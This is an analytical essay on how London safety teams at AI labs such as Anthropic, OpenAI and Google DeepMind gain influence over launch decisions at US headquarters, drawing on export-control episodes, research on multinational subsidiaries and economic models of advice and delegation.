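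Anthropic withdrew the models from everyone during the shutdown, so it did not show what happens when a launch goes ahead while foreign evaluators have no access. Greenberg Traurig advised companies to consider whether they need controls based on users' nationality. A lab with such controls could obey a similar future order by blocking only foreigners, and then launch to Americans on schedule. If the order arrived ten days before launch and lasted eighteen days, the London evaluator would regain access eight days after American customers had started using the model.

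### Ordinary limits inside the companies

Companies also limit access in normal times. They divide up weights and research so that one careless or disloyal employee can't take everything. They also restrict documents. Anthropic, for example, shares unredacted Risk Reports with "regular-clearance staff". Access depends on clearance, not location, so a London researcher with that clearance should be able to read the same report as a colleague in San Francisco, including details withheld from the public. The rule alone doesn't show how many people in London qualify, or how often their work depends on information above that level.

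There is little evidence on whether these limits differ by office, and it is mostly indirect. Anthropic's London post-training job is the best sign that the limits are not severe there, but people can train a model through internal tools without being able to copy its weights. OpenAI's promise that its London researchers would be responsible for parts of model development also implies substantial access, though the company has not published what that access includes.

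Export rules are an ordinary legal reason for some difference in access between offices. Labs typically keep their models on American servers, as Reddie noted, and let people elsewhere use them remotely. Copying weights to London would plainly be an export. The Biden administration briefly put model weights on the list of controlled technologies, but the Trump administration abandoned that rule in May 2025. A lab that expects the rules to change again has good reason to keep the weights in America, where a single letter from the US government can cut off the London office's access to them.

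Companies can also choose to withhold a model. Anthropic reportedly declined to give Britain's AI Security Institute its Mythos 5.1 model before the September launch, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. This is not evidence that Anthropic's London employees lost access too, because they work under different terms from a government tester.

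### Security against safety work

The government had serious reasons to worry about who could use these models. Lutnick wrote that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might get hold of them (Reuters, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*). Officials also suspected that a China-linked group had already used Mythos, one person familiar with the matter said (Albergotti, 2026, *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*). Both concerns justify careful checks on outsiders, but they don't by themselves justify excluding a known employee in London.

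The argument for restricting employees is different, because staff often use internal models that are more capable and less constrained than the public versions. Safety evaluators try to get those models to produce dangerous material, such as working cyberattacks or instructions for making weapons. A spy on an evaluation team would therefore have a good excuse to ask the questions a foreign government wants answered.

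A proposal in Just Security would vet employees according to what they can access. For most staff, the company would only check their legal status and search government watch lists. People who query unreleased models or run tests involving biological, chemical, nuclear or cyber threats would have their foreign contacts examined more closely. The few who could move model weights or switch off safeguards would get the most thorough vetting. This is much better than a ban by nationality, because a Briton with no suspicious ties could keep working. But it would burden safety staff more than most of their colleagues, since their job includes running dangerous tests and using models without safeguards.

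Some researchers would still lose access. An application for a deemed-export licence covers one person, who must stay away from the controlled work until officials decide. The separate rules on military technology set a policy of denying licences for Chinese nationals, and Just Security's contributors expect that labs may have to exclude them from certain weapons-related evaluations. The remaining staff might then miss attacks that the excluded researchers would have tried.

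The damage could also extend to hiring. About 70 per cent of leading AI researchers in the United States were foreign-born or foreign-educated as of July 2023, according to a Georgetown University research centre that Just Security cited. That figure overstates how many people a ban would affect, because it includes citizens, green-card holders and Americans who studied abroad, but it suggests that labs would struggle to replace the foreigners they lost. Before the June letter, administration officials had reportedly considered barring foreign employees from the most advanced models, but dropped the idea after companies objected.

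Those same military rules may be the most promising precedent for a London office. In some cases they let a company share restricted information with foreign staff who hold a security clearance from their own government, or who pass a check for ties to countries of concern. If the US government accepted a similar arrangement for AI, a British evaluator with British clearance could keep testing a model after the next export order.

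## How much do foreign units of multinational companies decide, and when does headquarters listen?

A researcher abroad who can test a model still needs someone at headquarters to act on the result. Business researchers have studied this problem in ordinary multinational companies for about forty years, mostly by surveying managers of foreign subsidiaries. They found that foreign units have considerable control over their own work but less influence on decisions headquarters makes for the whole company. Units gain that influence mainly when executives are already paying attention to them.

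### Who decides what in a foreign unit

Researchers usually measure subsidiary autonomy by asking managers who makes particular decisions. Keupp, Palmié and Gassmann (2011), in *Achieving Subsidiary Integration in International Innovation by Managerial “Tools”*, surveyed 287 foreign research and development (R&D) units of German and Swiss companies. A senior manager in each unit rated seven decisions on a scale from 1 (headquarters decides) to 7 (the unit decides).

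Three of the decisions were strategic: the overall direction of the lab's work, which new projects to pursue, and how to design products. The other four were operational: hiring and firing senior staff, training, salaries, and staff transfers. The labs averaged 4.9 for operational decisions and 4.4 for strategic ones. Both averages are above 4, the middle of the scale, so the average lab had slightly more say than headquarters even over strategic decisions.

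But these questions are about the lab's own agenda. Keupp and colleagues did not ask whether a lab could stop its parent company from launching a product, so an AI company's London team could score 7 on all seven questions and still have no influence on a release.

Averages across different kinds of decision can also mislead. Andrews (2021), in *Foreign Subsidiary Management in the Contemporary Multinational Enterprise*, pooled 131 studies covering 31,017 subsidiaries. Units that adapted their business to the local market had more autonomy overall, but less in studies of particular functions. Andrews linked this to other research suggesting that headquarters may keep control of core functions such as R&D. An office that runs its own sales and hiring can therefore look independent while headquarters directs its research.

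### When autonomy improves performance

Headquarters has a commercial reason to give a foreign unit autonomy if the unit performs better with it. *Subsidiary autonomy and subsidiary performance* (Geleilate, Andrews and Fainshmidt, 2020) pooled 94 studies covering 23,337 foreign subsidiaries to find out when this happens. In a later summary, Andrews wrote that autonomy generally improves performance, but not always.

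Andrews cited the 2020 meta-analysis in arguing that autonomy is more useful where the host country's institutions differ greatly from those at home, because local managers understand rules and customs that headquarters does not. British institutions are fairly familiar to American companies, so this argument gives a San Francisco headquarters little reason to grant its London office autonomy.

The speed of technical change may be more relevant to AI. *Subsidiary autonomy and performance in Japanese multinationals in Europe* (Kawai and Strange, 2014) found that autonomy had no direct benefit but was more favourable when technology was changing quickly and unpredictably, as AI is.

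It also matters which decisions the unit controls. In the survey of German and Swiss companies, a one-point rise in operational autonomy was associated with a rise of 0.18 points on a seven-point performance scale. Strategic autonomy made no detectable difference. A study of subsidiaries listed on Chinese stock exchanges from 2012 to 2015, *How does subsidiary autonomy influence performance?*, found that those with more strategic autonomy performed worse. So headquarters has somewhat more reason to let a foreign lab manage its own people than to let it choose its own direction.

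These results are a poor guide to safety work, though, because Keupp and colleagues measured performance by asking about return on investment, profit and cash flow. A safety team that delays a dangerous launch may reduce all three in the short run, and would then score badly on this measure.

### Which units get autonomy

Andrews also tested the likely causes of autonomy together. The strongest was the range of activities a unit carried out, with a coefficient of 0.115 on a scale where 1 would be a perfect relationship. Units that had performed well also tended to have more autonomy (0.077). Units that shared headquarters' goals had slightly less (−0.069), which is surprising because one would expect executives to give more freedom to people who want the same things they do.

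When he took each factor separately, units had less autonomy if they followed more formal rules (−0.181), had more social contact and cooperation with headquarters (−0.177), or communicated with it more often (−0.137). These relationships are weak, and even the strongest accounts for only about 3 per cent of the variation in autonomy. They also don't show which came first, since executives may talk more to the units they already control.

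A safety researcher may be better off with less autonomy. A London team that speaks to San Francisco every day will probably receive more instructions, but it will also hear about launch plans earlier and have more chances to object. A team that headquarters leaves alone may not hear about a launch until it is public.

### What kind of laboratory is the London office?

How a company controls a foreign laboratory depends on what the lab does. In 1997 Walter Kuemmerle, a business scholar, divided such labs into those that use what the company already knows and those that add to it. The first kind might adapt an American washing machine for European kitchens, while the second draws on talent and ideas abroad to create something the whole company can use.

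In 1998, Robert Nobel and Julian Birkinshaw divided foreign research units more finely, into three types. Local adaptors adjust products for one market, international adaptors do similar work for several, and international creators develop new technology for the whole company. Anthropic's and OpenAI's London researchers are closest to international creators, because they work on models that the companies will sell around the world rather than on versions for the British market.

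Becoming an international creator may reduce a lab's independence. Keupp and colleagues cite a 2007 study by Björn Ambos and Bodo Schlegelmilch, which found that headquarters controlled international creators more tightly than other labs and gave them the least freedom to set their own agenda. This is probably because other parts of the company depend on their work. A bad choice of project by an international creator may delay the whole company, whereas one by a local adaptor hurts a single market.

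Sixty per cent of the units in the 2011 survey did some R&D on behalf of the whole corporation, which business researchers call having a mandate. OpenAI promised its London office this kind of mandate when it said London would own parts of its model development. Labs with mandates performed somewhat better, by 0.31 points on the seven-point scale, but that may well be because companies give mandates to labs that are already good. A mandate should give London researchers more important work, but it probably won't give them more freedom to decide what that work is.

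Headquarters can control a lab without making every decision itself, either by writing procedures that everyone must follow or by relying on frequent contact and a shared outlook. Andrews noted that a unit under either kind of control can still be autonomous locally. An AI company's safety framework is an example of the first kind. It lets headquarters in San Francisco decide in advance what counts as an acceptable test, and leaves the London office to run it.

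A lab's autonomy can also change. Ambos, Asakawa and Ambos (2011), in *A dynamic perspective on subsidiary autonomy*, studied 73 overseas R&D units of German companies. Labs with strong past links to the rest of their company tended to gain autonomy later, while strong links to outside organisations could reduce it. The researchers concluded that a lab that wants autonomy should first build trust with headquarters.

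This can be true even if, as Andrews found, units in frequent contact with headquarters have less autonomy. Close contact may limit a lab this year and persuade executives to trust it three years later. The finding about outside links is more awkward for London, where the UK's AI Security Institute is one of the attractions for safety researchers. Working with the institute may help them find more flaws, but it might also make executives doubt the office's loyalty. The finding comes from only 73 labs, all German-owned, so it doesn't justify avoiding such work, but it does give London managers a reason to keep San Francisco informed about it.

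### Weight and voice

*Weight versus voice* (Bouquet and Birkinshaw, 2008) used questionnaires and company records from 283 foreign subsidiaries to study how they get attention from headquarters. It found that they do so through weight and voice. A subsidiary has weight if it occupies an important position in the company, for example because it operates in a large market, and voice if it makes its own efforts to be heard.

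The researchers also interviewed 50 executives at 30 companies. York University's *How Do Small Companies Attract the Attention of Their Corporate Parents?*, which summarizes the research for managers, divides voice into taking initiatives and building a profile. An initiative might be a new product, a new market or a new idea. NCR's Scottish subsidiary, for example, developed automatic teller machines. Building a profile means improving the unit's image, credibility and reputation inside the company.

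The AI companies' London offices are gaining influence, but safety researchers don't hold most of it. The European demand that Pip White stressed gives executives a reason to listen to London's sales managers, who may want the next model released as soon as possible. A larger office could even make a safety team's position harder if headquarters mainly hears from London that customers are waiting.

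A safety team can have influence of its own if the company can't do without it. In *Headquarters’ Attention and Its Effect on Subsidiary Performance*, Ambos and Birkinshaw (2010) measured a unit's power by comparing how much it affected other units with how much it depended on them. By this measure, a London team is powerful if San Francisco cannot finish a model's evaluation without it, but less so if it relies on San Francisco for models, computing power and engineers. An export order like the one in June would immediately reduce the team's power.

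Ambos and Birkinshaw measured attention by asking managers how much their unit received compared with similar markets, and whether headquarters offered support such as career opportunities and help in spreading good practices. They also counted how often the parent company's annual report mentioned the unit. Their sample of 283 subsidiaries in Australia, Canada and Britain appears to be the same one that Bouquet and Birkinshaw used, so the two papers are not independent evidence.

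The most useful result for a safety team is in the paper's table of correlations, where headquarters' attention had a fairly strong correlation with initiatives (0.54), a weaker one with power (0.27), and one with autonomy that was too small to distinguish from zero (0.11). A unit can therefore run its own affairs without anyone at headquarters noticing, or have executives' full attention despite having little freedom.

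Attention from headquarters did not by itself improve a unit's financial performance. It helped when the unit also had autonomy, power or a record of initiatives, though all these factors together explained less than a tenth of the differences between units. Executives' interest seems to help only a unit that can act on it. For a London safety team, that probably means having a test result or a finished safeguard ready when somebody in San Francisco asks.

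Researchers disagree somewhat about whether small units can rely on voice. The York summary advises subsidiaries that lack weight to take initiatives and build their profile. *Trapped in a vicious circle* (2017) argues that this advice fails the units that need it most, because a unit with little weight cannot get a hearing for its initiatives, so it gains no influence and its weight stays low. The argument is theoretical, and the survey evidence is less pessimistic, but the danger is real for a new safety team whose good work nobody in San Francisco has yet had reason to read.

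*The attention game* argues, partly from interviews with managers and consultants, that executives give more attention to their subsidiary in a country when other companies give attention to their own subsidiaries there. OpenAI and Anthropic announced large expansions in London within about two months of each other in 2026, so each may have made the other take the city more seriously. However, an executive who is very interested in London may still not read an evaluator's report.

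### From attention to influence

Headquarters' attention is only useful to a safety researcher if it changes what headquarters does. Gorgijevski, Holmström Lind and Lagerström (2022), in *Subsidiary strategic influence*, tested this with a survey of 110 foreign-owned subsidiaries in Sweden. They asked managers how much their unit had influenced the parent company's R&D investments and its introduction of new products, which is quite close to a deployment decision.

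The average answer to both questions was 3.4 out of 7, a full point below the score that foreign labs gave for control of their own strategy in the German and Swiss survey. The two surveys asked different companies different questions, so the size of the gap means little, but a lower score is what one would expect. Answers varied widely, and some units evidently had a lot of influence.

Gorgijevski and colleagues tested whether a unit gains influence by showing commitment to the company's goals, or by researching customers and markets carefully before proposing something to headquarters. Neither had a reliable direct effect, but both were associated with more attention from headquarters, and more attention was associated with more influence. That second association was fairly strong, at 0.52 in the final model.

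Ambos, Andersson and Birkinshaw (2010), in *What are the consequences of initiative-taking in multinational subsidiaries?*, had reached a similar result: subsidiaries could not increase their influence through initiatives unless they got headquarters' attention. Initiatives increased a unit's autonomy directly, but they also led headquarters to monitor the unit more closely, which reduced its autonomy again. A safety team should mind this less than a sales manager might, because closer monitoring means that somebody at headquarters is looking at its work.

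The Swedish survey measured everything at one time, an important weakness that its authors acknowledge. Influence may have produced attention instead of the other way round, since executives talk more to people whose advice they already take. The response rate among subsidiaries was also below 20%, and managers with an interesting relationship with headquarters may have been more willing to answer.

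Even so, the finding fits the London evaluator with the hospital flaw and ten days until launch. Like the careful market research in the Swedish survey, her tests are necessary but not enough. The people preparing the launch will probably read her report that day if they already know her and discuss results with her every week. If they have never heard of her, she has to establish her credibility and make her case in the same ten days.

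Researchers use the term "issue selling" for the work of getting senior managers to take up a concern, and much of that work happens before anyone makes a pitch. Gorgijevski and colleagues drew on earlier work suggesting that executives prefer information that supports their existing beliefs, so a unit with an unwelcome message needs to prepare especially well. The evaluator should expect staff in San Francisco to look for mistakes in her test. She would do well to have a colleague repeat it, record exactly which prompts she used, and propose a classifier that would block the attack.

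Headquarters also sometimes ignores a subsidiary's efforts to get attention because it sees them as empire-building. A London manager who sends a warning about hospital software together with a request for ten more evaluators gives executives an easy reason to discount the warning. Even if the request is justified, it should wait until after the launch decision.

### Distance, time zones and travel

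Distance alone does not seem to determine how much freedom a unit has. Andrews found no reliable relationship between a subsidiary's autonomy and its physical distance from headquarters. But distance does affect how a unit gets noticed. Bouquet and Birkinshaw found that it changed the relationship between a subsidiary's voice and the attention it received. According to the York summary, initiatives and profile-building are especially important for units far from headquarters.

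However, physical distance is a poor measure of the problem between London and San Francisco. Johannesburg is slightly further from London than San Francisco is, but it is only one or two hours ahead. A London manager can telephone Johannesburg at almost any time in the working day, while people in London and San Francisco who both work from nine to six share only one hour. A study that counts only miles would treat these two cases as nearly the same.

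The time difference is most harmful when a decision needs several rounds of discussion. If staff in San Francisco send a question after their London colleagues have gone home, the answer arrives the next day, and three questions can use up three of the evaluator's ten days. London staff can create more overlap by regularly working late, and satellite offices usually make this adjustment rather than headquarters.

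Travel could help, though the evidence is indirect. Gorgijevski and colleagues counted frequent exchanges of ideas with headquarters' managers as part of the attention a unit receives, and the study of German labs found that strong internal links brought benefits later. A London evaluator who spends two months in San Francisco learns who really prepares launch decisions and which reports they read, and she can still use that knowledge when she goes home. A short visit during a crisis is less useful because it gives people little time to learn whether they can trust her.

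Companies can also move staff from headquarters to the satellite office. Someone transferred from San Francisco to London brings contacts that a local recruit would need years to build, and can tell an evaluator which executive to call. But the London team may come to depend on that one person, whose contacts will fade and who may move back. Exchanging staff regularly would be safer than relying on a single well-connected manager.

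### What carries over to a safety team

A subsidiary in these surveys is typically a whole business with its own chief executive, customers and revenue. The Swedish units usually had around 100 employees and made physical products. A safety team is a small group inside an office, and its members may report to managers in San Francisco rather than to the head of the London office. Google DeepMind has its own leaders in London, so it resembles these subsidiaries more than Anthropic's or OpenAI's London teams do.

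For this reason, findings about a subsidiary's weight apply poorly to safety researchers. Executives can value the London office highly for its growing market and still ignore the 60 or so researchers who work there. Findings about individual relationships probably apply better. An evaluator whose manager works in San Francisco may reach the decision-makers more directly than the head of a Swedish factory can.

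A bigger difference is that subsidiary initiatives usually offer headquarters a way to make money, while following a safety warning may mean giving up revenue for a while. The surveys also measured mostly friendly attention, such as help, praise and interest in local products, which an office could lose when it asks for a delay. On the other hand, AI companies hire safety researchers to find problems, so a warning from one is less of an intrusion than an unexpected product proposal from a distant factory might be. Executives also have reasons to fear an incident that becomes public. It is hard to say which effect is stronger, and economic models are better suited than these surveys to studying whether headquarters benefits from following such advice.

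Self-reporting is another problem. Keupp and colleagues checked some of their answers with the parent companies and with a second manager in the unit, which is more checking than most surveys include. But Gorgijevski and colleagues relied on one manager's view of the unit's influence. Managers may take credit for decisions that headquarters would have made anyway, and the survey had no question about what would have happened without them. The average of 3.4 out of 7 may therefore be too high. It could also be too low, because a manager may not know that an executive dropped a plan after reading the unit's report.

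The finding that attention comes before influence holds up best despite these differences. It appears in both the Swedish survey and the earlier work on initiatives. Executives have limited time and cannot act on a report they haven't read, whether or not the unit that sent it runs factories or earns profits. The distinction between autonomy and influence also holds. Headquarters tightly controls labs that serve the whole company, and this may be even more true in AI, where one model serves nearly every market.

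The numbers from studies of multinationals can't be used to estimate how much influence a London safety team has, or how much a few more meetings would add. A better way to judge the team's position is to count how often, in a month without a crisis, the people who prepare launch decisions ask for its opinion before it offers one.

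## When does it pay headquarters to follow advice it is free to ignore?

Headquarters benefits from following an adviser who knows more than its executives and wants roughly what they want. Economists have worked out how much more the adviser must know and how closely their goals must match. Their theories explain why an executive who is free to overrule a researcher in London might choose not to, and why he might stop deferring to her on the most important launches.

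### Why busy executives defer

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) models a boss and an adviser who each try to find out which of several projects is worth doing, though only the boss has the right to choose. In an AI launch, a "project" could be a change to the plan, such as a new classifier or a shorter list of first users. Choosing no project would mean launching as planned.

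Headquarters investigates and learns the best option with probability E, in which case it picks its own favourite. If its investigation fails, it relies on the adviser. She learns what the options are worth with probability e, and when she does, she recommends the one she likes best. Headquarters accepts because her choice is good for it on average, while a change picked at random could be disastrous. She therefore has real authority with probability (1 − E)e.

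If e is 0.8 and E is 0.3, the adviser effectively decides with probability (1 − 0.3) × 0.8 = 0.56. If the executives look more closely and E rises to 0.7, that probability falls to (1 − 0.7) × 0.8 = 0.24, even though her expertise and formal rights haven't changed.

Headquarters has more reason to investigate for itself when more is at stake. Its expected payoff is EB + (1 − E)eαB, minus the cost of investigating. E is the probability that headquarters identifies its own favourite option, and e is the probability that the adviser identifies theirs. B is headquarters' gain from its own favourite, and α is the fraction of that gain it gets, on average, from the adviser's. The benefit of investigating slightly harder is proportional to (1 − αe)B. With e = 0.8, that is 0.28B for an adviser whose goals are close to headquarters' (α = 0.9) and 0.6B for one whose goals are further away (α = 0.5).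 Both figures rise with B, so executives who would accept London's recommendation on a minor update may study every detail of a flagship launch.

Close attention from headquarters can also discourage the adviser. Her reward for learning more is proportional to 1 − E, because in this theory her work matters only when headquarters is uninformed. If E rose to 0.7 and e fell from 0.8 to 0.5 as a result, her chance of deciding would drop to 0.15. This effect is probably weaker for safety researchers, many of whom would be glad to see executives study the problem themselves.

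Aghion and Tirole found that urgency increases an adviser's real authority, because a boss with little time checks a proposal only briefly before approving it. But their theory has only one adviser. The London evaluator who finds the hospital flaw ten days before launch is competing with product managers, who have usually proposed a date and a set of safeguards long before she writes her report. An executive with no time to investigate may approve their plan, which gives them the real authority. She benefits from his lack of time only if her classifier is already in the plan when he sees it, so she should try to persuade the people who write it.

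Real authority is also different from influence. Suppose her report alarms the executives, and they repeat the attack themselves, study the options and choose a fix she didn't recommend. Her report changes the launch, even though she has no real authority over the choice of fix.

She may not always want to start such an investigation, though. Aghion and Tirole considered an adviser who can share what she already knows to make it easier for headquarters to inform itself. She gains from doing so only if β is greater than e, where β is the fraction of her best possible outcome that she expects from headquarters' own favourite. If e = 0.8, she must expect more than 80 per cent of her best outcome. A London team that expects less than this from San Francisco's favourite has a reason to keep its early, ambiguous results to itself.

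### Advice that nobody can check

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) studies an adviser who knows the truth but can't prove it. She can say whatever she likes without penalty. Headquarters knows that her preferences differ from its own and interprets her words accordingly.

The standard example uses a scale from 0 to 1, which here can represent how strict a model's safeguards are. Headquarters would choose a setting of θ if it knew all the facts, but before hearing advice it considers every value of θ equally likely. The adviser knows θ but prefers θ + b. If b is 0.1, she always wants safeguards one-tenth of the scale stricter than an informed headquarters would choose. Each side's loss is the square of the distance between the actual setting and the one it wants.

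The researcher can't credibly report an exact number. If headquarters believed her, she would say 0.6 when the truth was 0.5. Once headquarters learned to subtract 0.1, she would say 0.7, and so on. Headquarters can trust only broad categories, because exaggerating by a whole category would change the setting by more than she wants.

An adviser whose θ lies exactly on the border between two categories must be indifferent between the two settings that headquarters would choose, which makes each category 4b wider than the one below it. With N categories, the narrowest has width 1/N − 2(N − 1)b. That width must be positive, so the number of credible messages is at most the largest whole number N for which 2N(N − 1)b < 1.

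With b = 0.02, at most five messages are possible, since N = 5 gives 0.8, which is less than 1, and N = 6 gives 1.2, which is not. With b = 0.1, at most two are possible, since N = 2 gives 0.4 and N = 3 gives 1.2. With b = 0.25, N = 2 gives exactly 1, so the adviser can only send the same message every time, which tells headquarters nothing.

At b = 0.1, the border between the two categories is at 0.3. "Low risk" means that θ is between 0 and 0.3, and headquarters sets the safeguards at 0.15. "High risk" means that θ is between 0.3 and 1, and headquarters sets them at 0.65. Because the "low risk" message is much more precise, executives learn the most from a researcher known for caution when she says that a model is safe, and rather little from her unsupported warnings.

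These numbers are upper limits. Jain and Roy (2026) note in *Designing Public Information for Strategic Advice* that it is always possible for no information to pass. If executives ignore everything London sends, London has no reason to choose its words carefully, which makes the executives right to ignore them. Both sides would be better off with the larger number of messages, but they may never reach it.

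Jain and Roy also studied a disagreement that changes with business conditions. Their regional manager wants to expand more than headquarters does, especially when demand looks strong, so headquarters trusts her least when the market is most promising. A safety researcher wants more caution than headquarters does, but the same thing could happen to her. If a model looks likely to be very profitable, executives may want lighter safeguards while her view stays the same. The gap b would then be widest, and headquarters would trust her advice least, at the launches where the company has the most to gain.

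People are somewhat more honest than this theory predicts. Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof (2026), in *Leveraging private information when interests diverge*, tested 466 people in an Amsterdam laboratory. A "manager" chose among three projects, but only a "worker" knew which of four situations they were in. The two wanted the same project in three of the situations and different ones in the fourth. Workers almost always told the truth when their interests matched the manager's, and most of the distortion occurred in the fourth situation.

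This may describe an AI company better than a constant b does. Executives and safety researchers presumably agree about most findings, such as the discovery that a model reveals customers' passwords. If they disagree only about a few hard cases, a researcher's unsupported opinion can be worth a lot in every other case.

### Handing over the decision

Headquarters could avoid relying on unreliable advice by letting the adviser decide. The decision would then reflect everything she knows, but it would always reflect her bias too. Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, compared the two arrangements and found that headquarters should delegate if the disagreement is small relative to its own uncertainty.

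In the standard example, headquarters loses b² if it delegates, because the safeguards are then always set b away from the level it prefers. With the best possible advice, its expected loss is 1/(12N²) + (N² − 1)b²/3. With no advice, it sets the safeguards at 0.5, and its expected loss is 1/12, or about 0.083.

At b = 0.1, the loss is 0.010 if headquarters delegates and about 0.031 if it takes advice. On the original scale, the typical error is 0.1 with delegation, about 0.18 with advice and about 0.29 with neither. At b = 0.3, advice conveys no information and delegating gives a loss of 0.09, slightly more than guessing does, so headquarters does better to keep control and guess. Delegating and guessing give equal losses when b is about 0.289.

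Headquarters can also delegate within limits. *Authority, Communication, and Internal Markets* (Foerster and Habermacher, 2025) applies this idea to multinational companies. In the standard example, headquarters does best by letting the adviser choose any setting up to 1 − b, which reduces its loss to b² − 4b³/3.

| Difference in preferences (b) | Most messages possible | Loss with advice | Loss with full delegation | Loss with capped delegation |
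|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 5 | 0.0065 | 0.0004 | 0.0004 |
| 0.10 | 2 | 0.031 | 0.010 | 0.009 |
| 0.25 | 1 | 0.083 | 0.063 | 0.042 |
| 0.30 | 1 | 0.083 | 0.090 | 0.054 |

When disagreement is serious, as in the last row (b = 0.3), headquarters should not hand over full control, but it would still gain by letting the adviser choose any setting up to 0.7. An AI company could do something similar by letting its London evaluators tighten a classifier or shorten the list of first users on their own, while requiring San Francisco's approval to cancel a launch.

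Dessein found that keeping a veto over the London office's decisions usually leaves headquarters worse off than delegating without one, unless the disagreement is extreme. An adviser who needs approval has a reason to propose what she thinks will pass, and headquarters then loses some of the information it delegated to get. Aghion and Tirole described an alternative in which the adviser acts first and reversing her decision is burdensome for headquarters. An executive who had to explain each reversal to the board in writing, for example, would probably save reversals for cases he cared about.

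Dessein also found that headquarters sometimes does best to delegate to an intermediary whose preferences lie between its own and the adviser's. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, who approves relevant deployment decisions, could be such an intermediary if more cautious than the product managers but less cautious than the evaluators.

All these results depend on how uncertain headquarters is initially. Suppose that months of testing have already narrowed the right setting to a range 0.2 wide. Headquarters can choose the middle of that range and expect to lose only 0.2²/12, or about 0.003. Delegating to an adviser with b = 0.1 would now lead to a loss three times as large. Her advice is also useless, because a difference of 0.1 is half of the remaining range, and advice becomes useless once the difference reaches a quarter of the range. Six months earlier, the same adviser could have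 been worth listening to. A researcher who has only an opinion should therefore give it early, before executives feel sure.

Companies delegate less than the standard example suggests they should. Aghion and Tirole observed that they tend to keep central control of decisions that affect the whole firm's image or strategy, as the release of a new flagship model does. In the Amsterdam experiment, managers often kept the decision for themselves and relied on the worker's messages. When they did delegate, they limited the worker's options more tightly as interests diverged. When practice rounds required them to delegate, managers left all three projects open 66 per cent of the time if the chance of a conflict was 25 per cent, but only 13 per cent if it was 60 per cent.

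### Evidence that San Francisco can check

The London evaluator can back up her opinion with the exact prompts that made the model break into the hospital record system, and an engineer in San Francisco can run them that afternoon. Economists call this hard information, which is information the recipient can verify. Because she can't exaggerate a result that the engineer can repeat, Crawford and Sobel's limit on the number of messages no longer applies.

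Headquarters then knows the facts and can choose the setting it prefers. In the standard example, its loss falls to zero, compared with 0.010 if it delegated to an adviser with b = 0.1. So hard evidence gives the researcher more influence over the decision but removes headquarters' reason to let her make it. She should also expect executives to do what they think her evidence warrants, which may be less than she would have done.

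Hard evidence can make silence informative. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2009) traces the theory of verifiable disclosure to Grossman (1981) and Milgrom (1981), in whose theories people can withhold information but can't lie.

Suppose a product team has measured how often its model can break into a computer system, and the rate could be anything from 0 to 100 per cent. The team wants to launch, so it is happy to show executives a low rate. If it shows nothing, they might first assume an average rate of 50 per cent. But any team with a rate below 50 would have disclosed it, so the teams that disclose nothing must average about 75. Teams with rates between 50 and 75 then have a reason to disclose too, and this repeats until only a team with the worst possible rate gains nothing by disclosing. Executives should therefore treat a missing result as a very bad one.

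This argument works only if executives know that the team has the result, because otherwise the team can claim that it never ran the test. Executives must also know which way the team leans, be willing to draw the harsh conclusion, and be able to verify what the team shows them. Showing the result must place almost no burden on the team.

Conversely, everyone knows that a cautious evaluator would report a dangerous result, so if London sends nothing, executives may reasonably conclude that the model passed. They would be wrong if her team had run out of time or lost access to the model, as Anthropic's foreign staff did in June. A shared list of planned tests would solve much of this. If London is due to test attacks on hospital systems by Thursday, an empty entry on Friday shows that somebody still has to run the test.

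Adding evaluators doesn't always help. According to *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating*, when disclosing verifiable evidence takes effort, people in some conditions reveal less if others may disclose it too, and having more people who could report can leave the decision-maker worse off. For example, writing up a test properly can take days, so if teams in London and San Francisco have both noticed the same odd behaviour, each may leave the report to the other.

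Some of what executives need to know also remains a matter of opinion. The prompts show that the attack works, but not how many criminals would find it or how long hospitals would take to fix their software. An executive could accept the evaluator's test and still dismiss her estimate of the harm as typical caution. The evaluator could get evidence for part of that estimate by giving the model to a colleague who doesn't know about the flaw and recording how long he takes to find it.

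### What distance changes

Moving a researcher from San Francisco to London probably does little to b. The move itself doesn't make her want stricter safeguards, and a safety researcher at headquarters may disagree with the product managers just as much. Over several years, different colleagues and a different public debate might shift her views, but there is no good evidence on how far.

Executives' beliefs about b may depend more on distance. These theories assume that everyone knows how large the disagreement is. In practice, an executive has to guess, and he will probably guess worse about someone he rarely meets. If a researcher's true b is 0.02 but the executive treats it as 0.25, he will ignore opinions that could have conveyed five levels of risk.

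E is low for many foreign subsidiaries because they have local knowledge. But an evaluator in London studies the same AI model as her colleagues in San Francisco, so executives can ask them instead. She knows more than they do only if she is better at running a test or has run one that nobody else has.

Distance alone barely affects e, her own chance of being informed, but an export order could reduce it sharply. If e fell from 0.8 to 0.1 while E stayed at 0.3, her chance of deciding would fall from 0.56 to 0.07, however much the executives trusted her.

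Distance most directly affects communication, which Aghion and Tirole's basic theory treats as free and immediate. One could add a probability p that her recommendation reaches executives, and that they understand it, before they have to choose. Her real authority would then be (1 − E)ep. If time zones and missed calls reduce p to 0.75, her real authority falls from 0.56 to 0.42. The loss matters, but it is much smaller than the loss from an export order, and a company can reverse most of it by sending her results to someone in San Francisco who can explain them while she is asleep.

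## What does DeepMind's history inside Google show?

Google has owned DeepMind, a London AI lab, for almost thirteen years. DeepMind's founders won unusual promises when they sold the company, but failed to turn them into lasting legal independence. They later gained a large role in Google's main AI products by becoming more closely tied to the rest of the company. Staff below them have had little success in disputes over military contracts, and some are now seeking the right to negotiate through a union.

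### The 2014 sale and the ethics board

Google bought DeepMind in January 2014 for a reported £400 million. The founders, Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman, wanted to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match people at most kinds of thinking, and worried about who would control it. Google agreed to set up an ethics board. In an interview published in January 2015, Hassabis told the journalist Steven Levy that the sale agreement also ruled out military and intelligence uses of DeepMind's technology.

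In 2019 the Economist's magazine *1843* reported that Google and DeepMind had signed an agreement putting any AGI the lab built under the ethics board's control. That would have given people outside Google's management formal authority over a deployment decision. London safety researchers have no such authority today. But AGI was a distant prospect in 2014, so the agreement may never have applied to anything Google was releasing.

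Google never published the agreement or a list of the board's members. The board held its first meeting in 2015 at SpaceX, the rocket company run by Elon Musk, who co-founded a rival lab, OpenAI, later that year. Neither company has said publicly whether the board ever changed a decision at Google.

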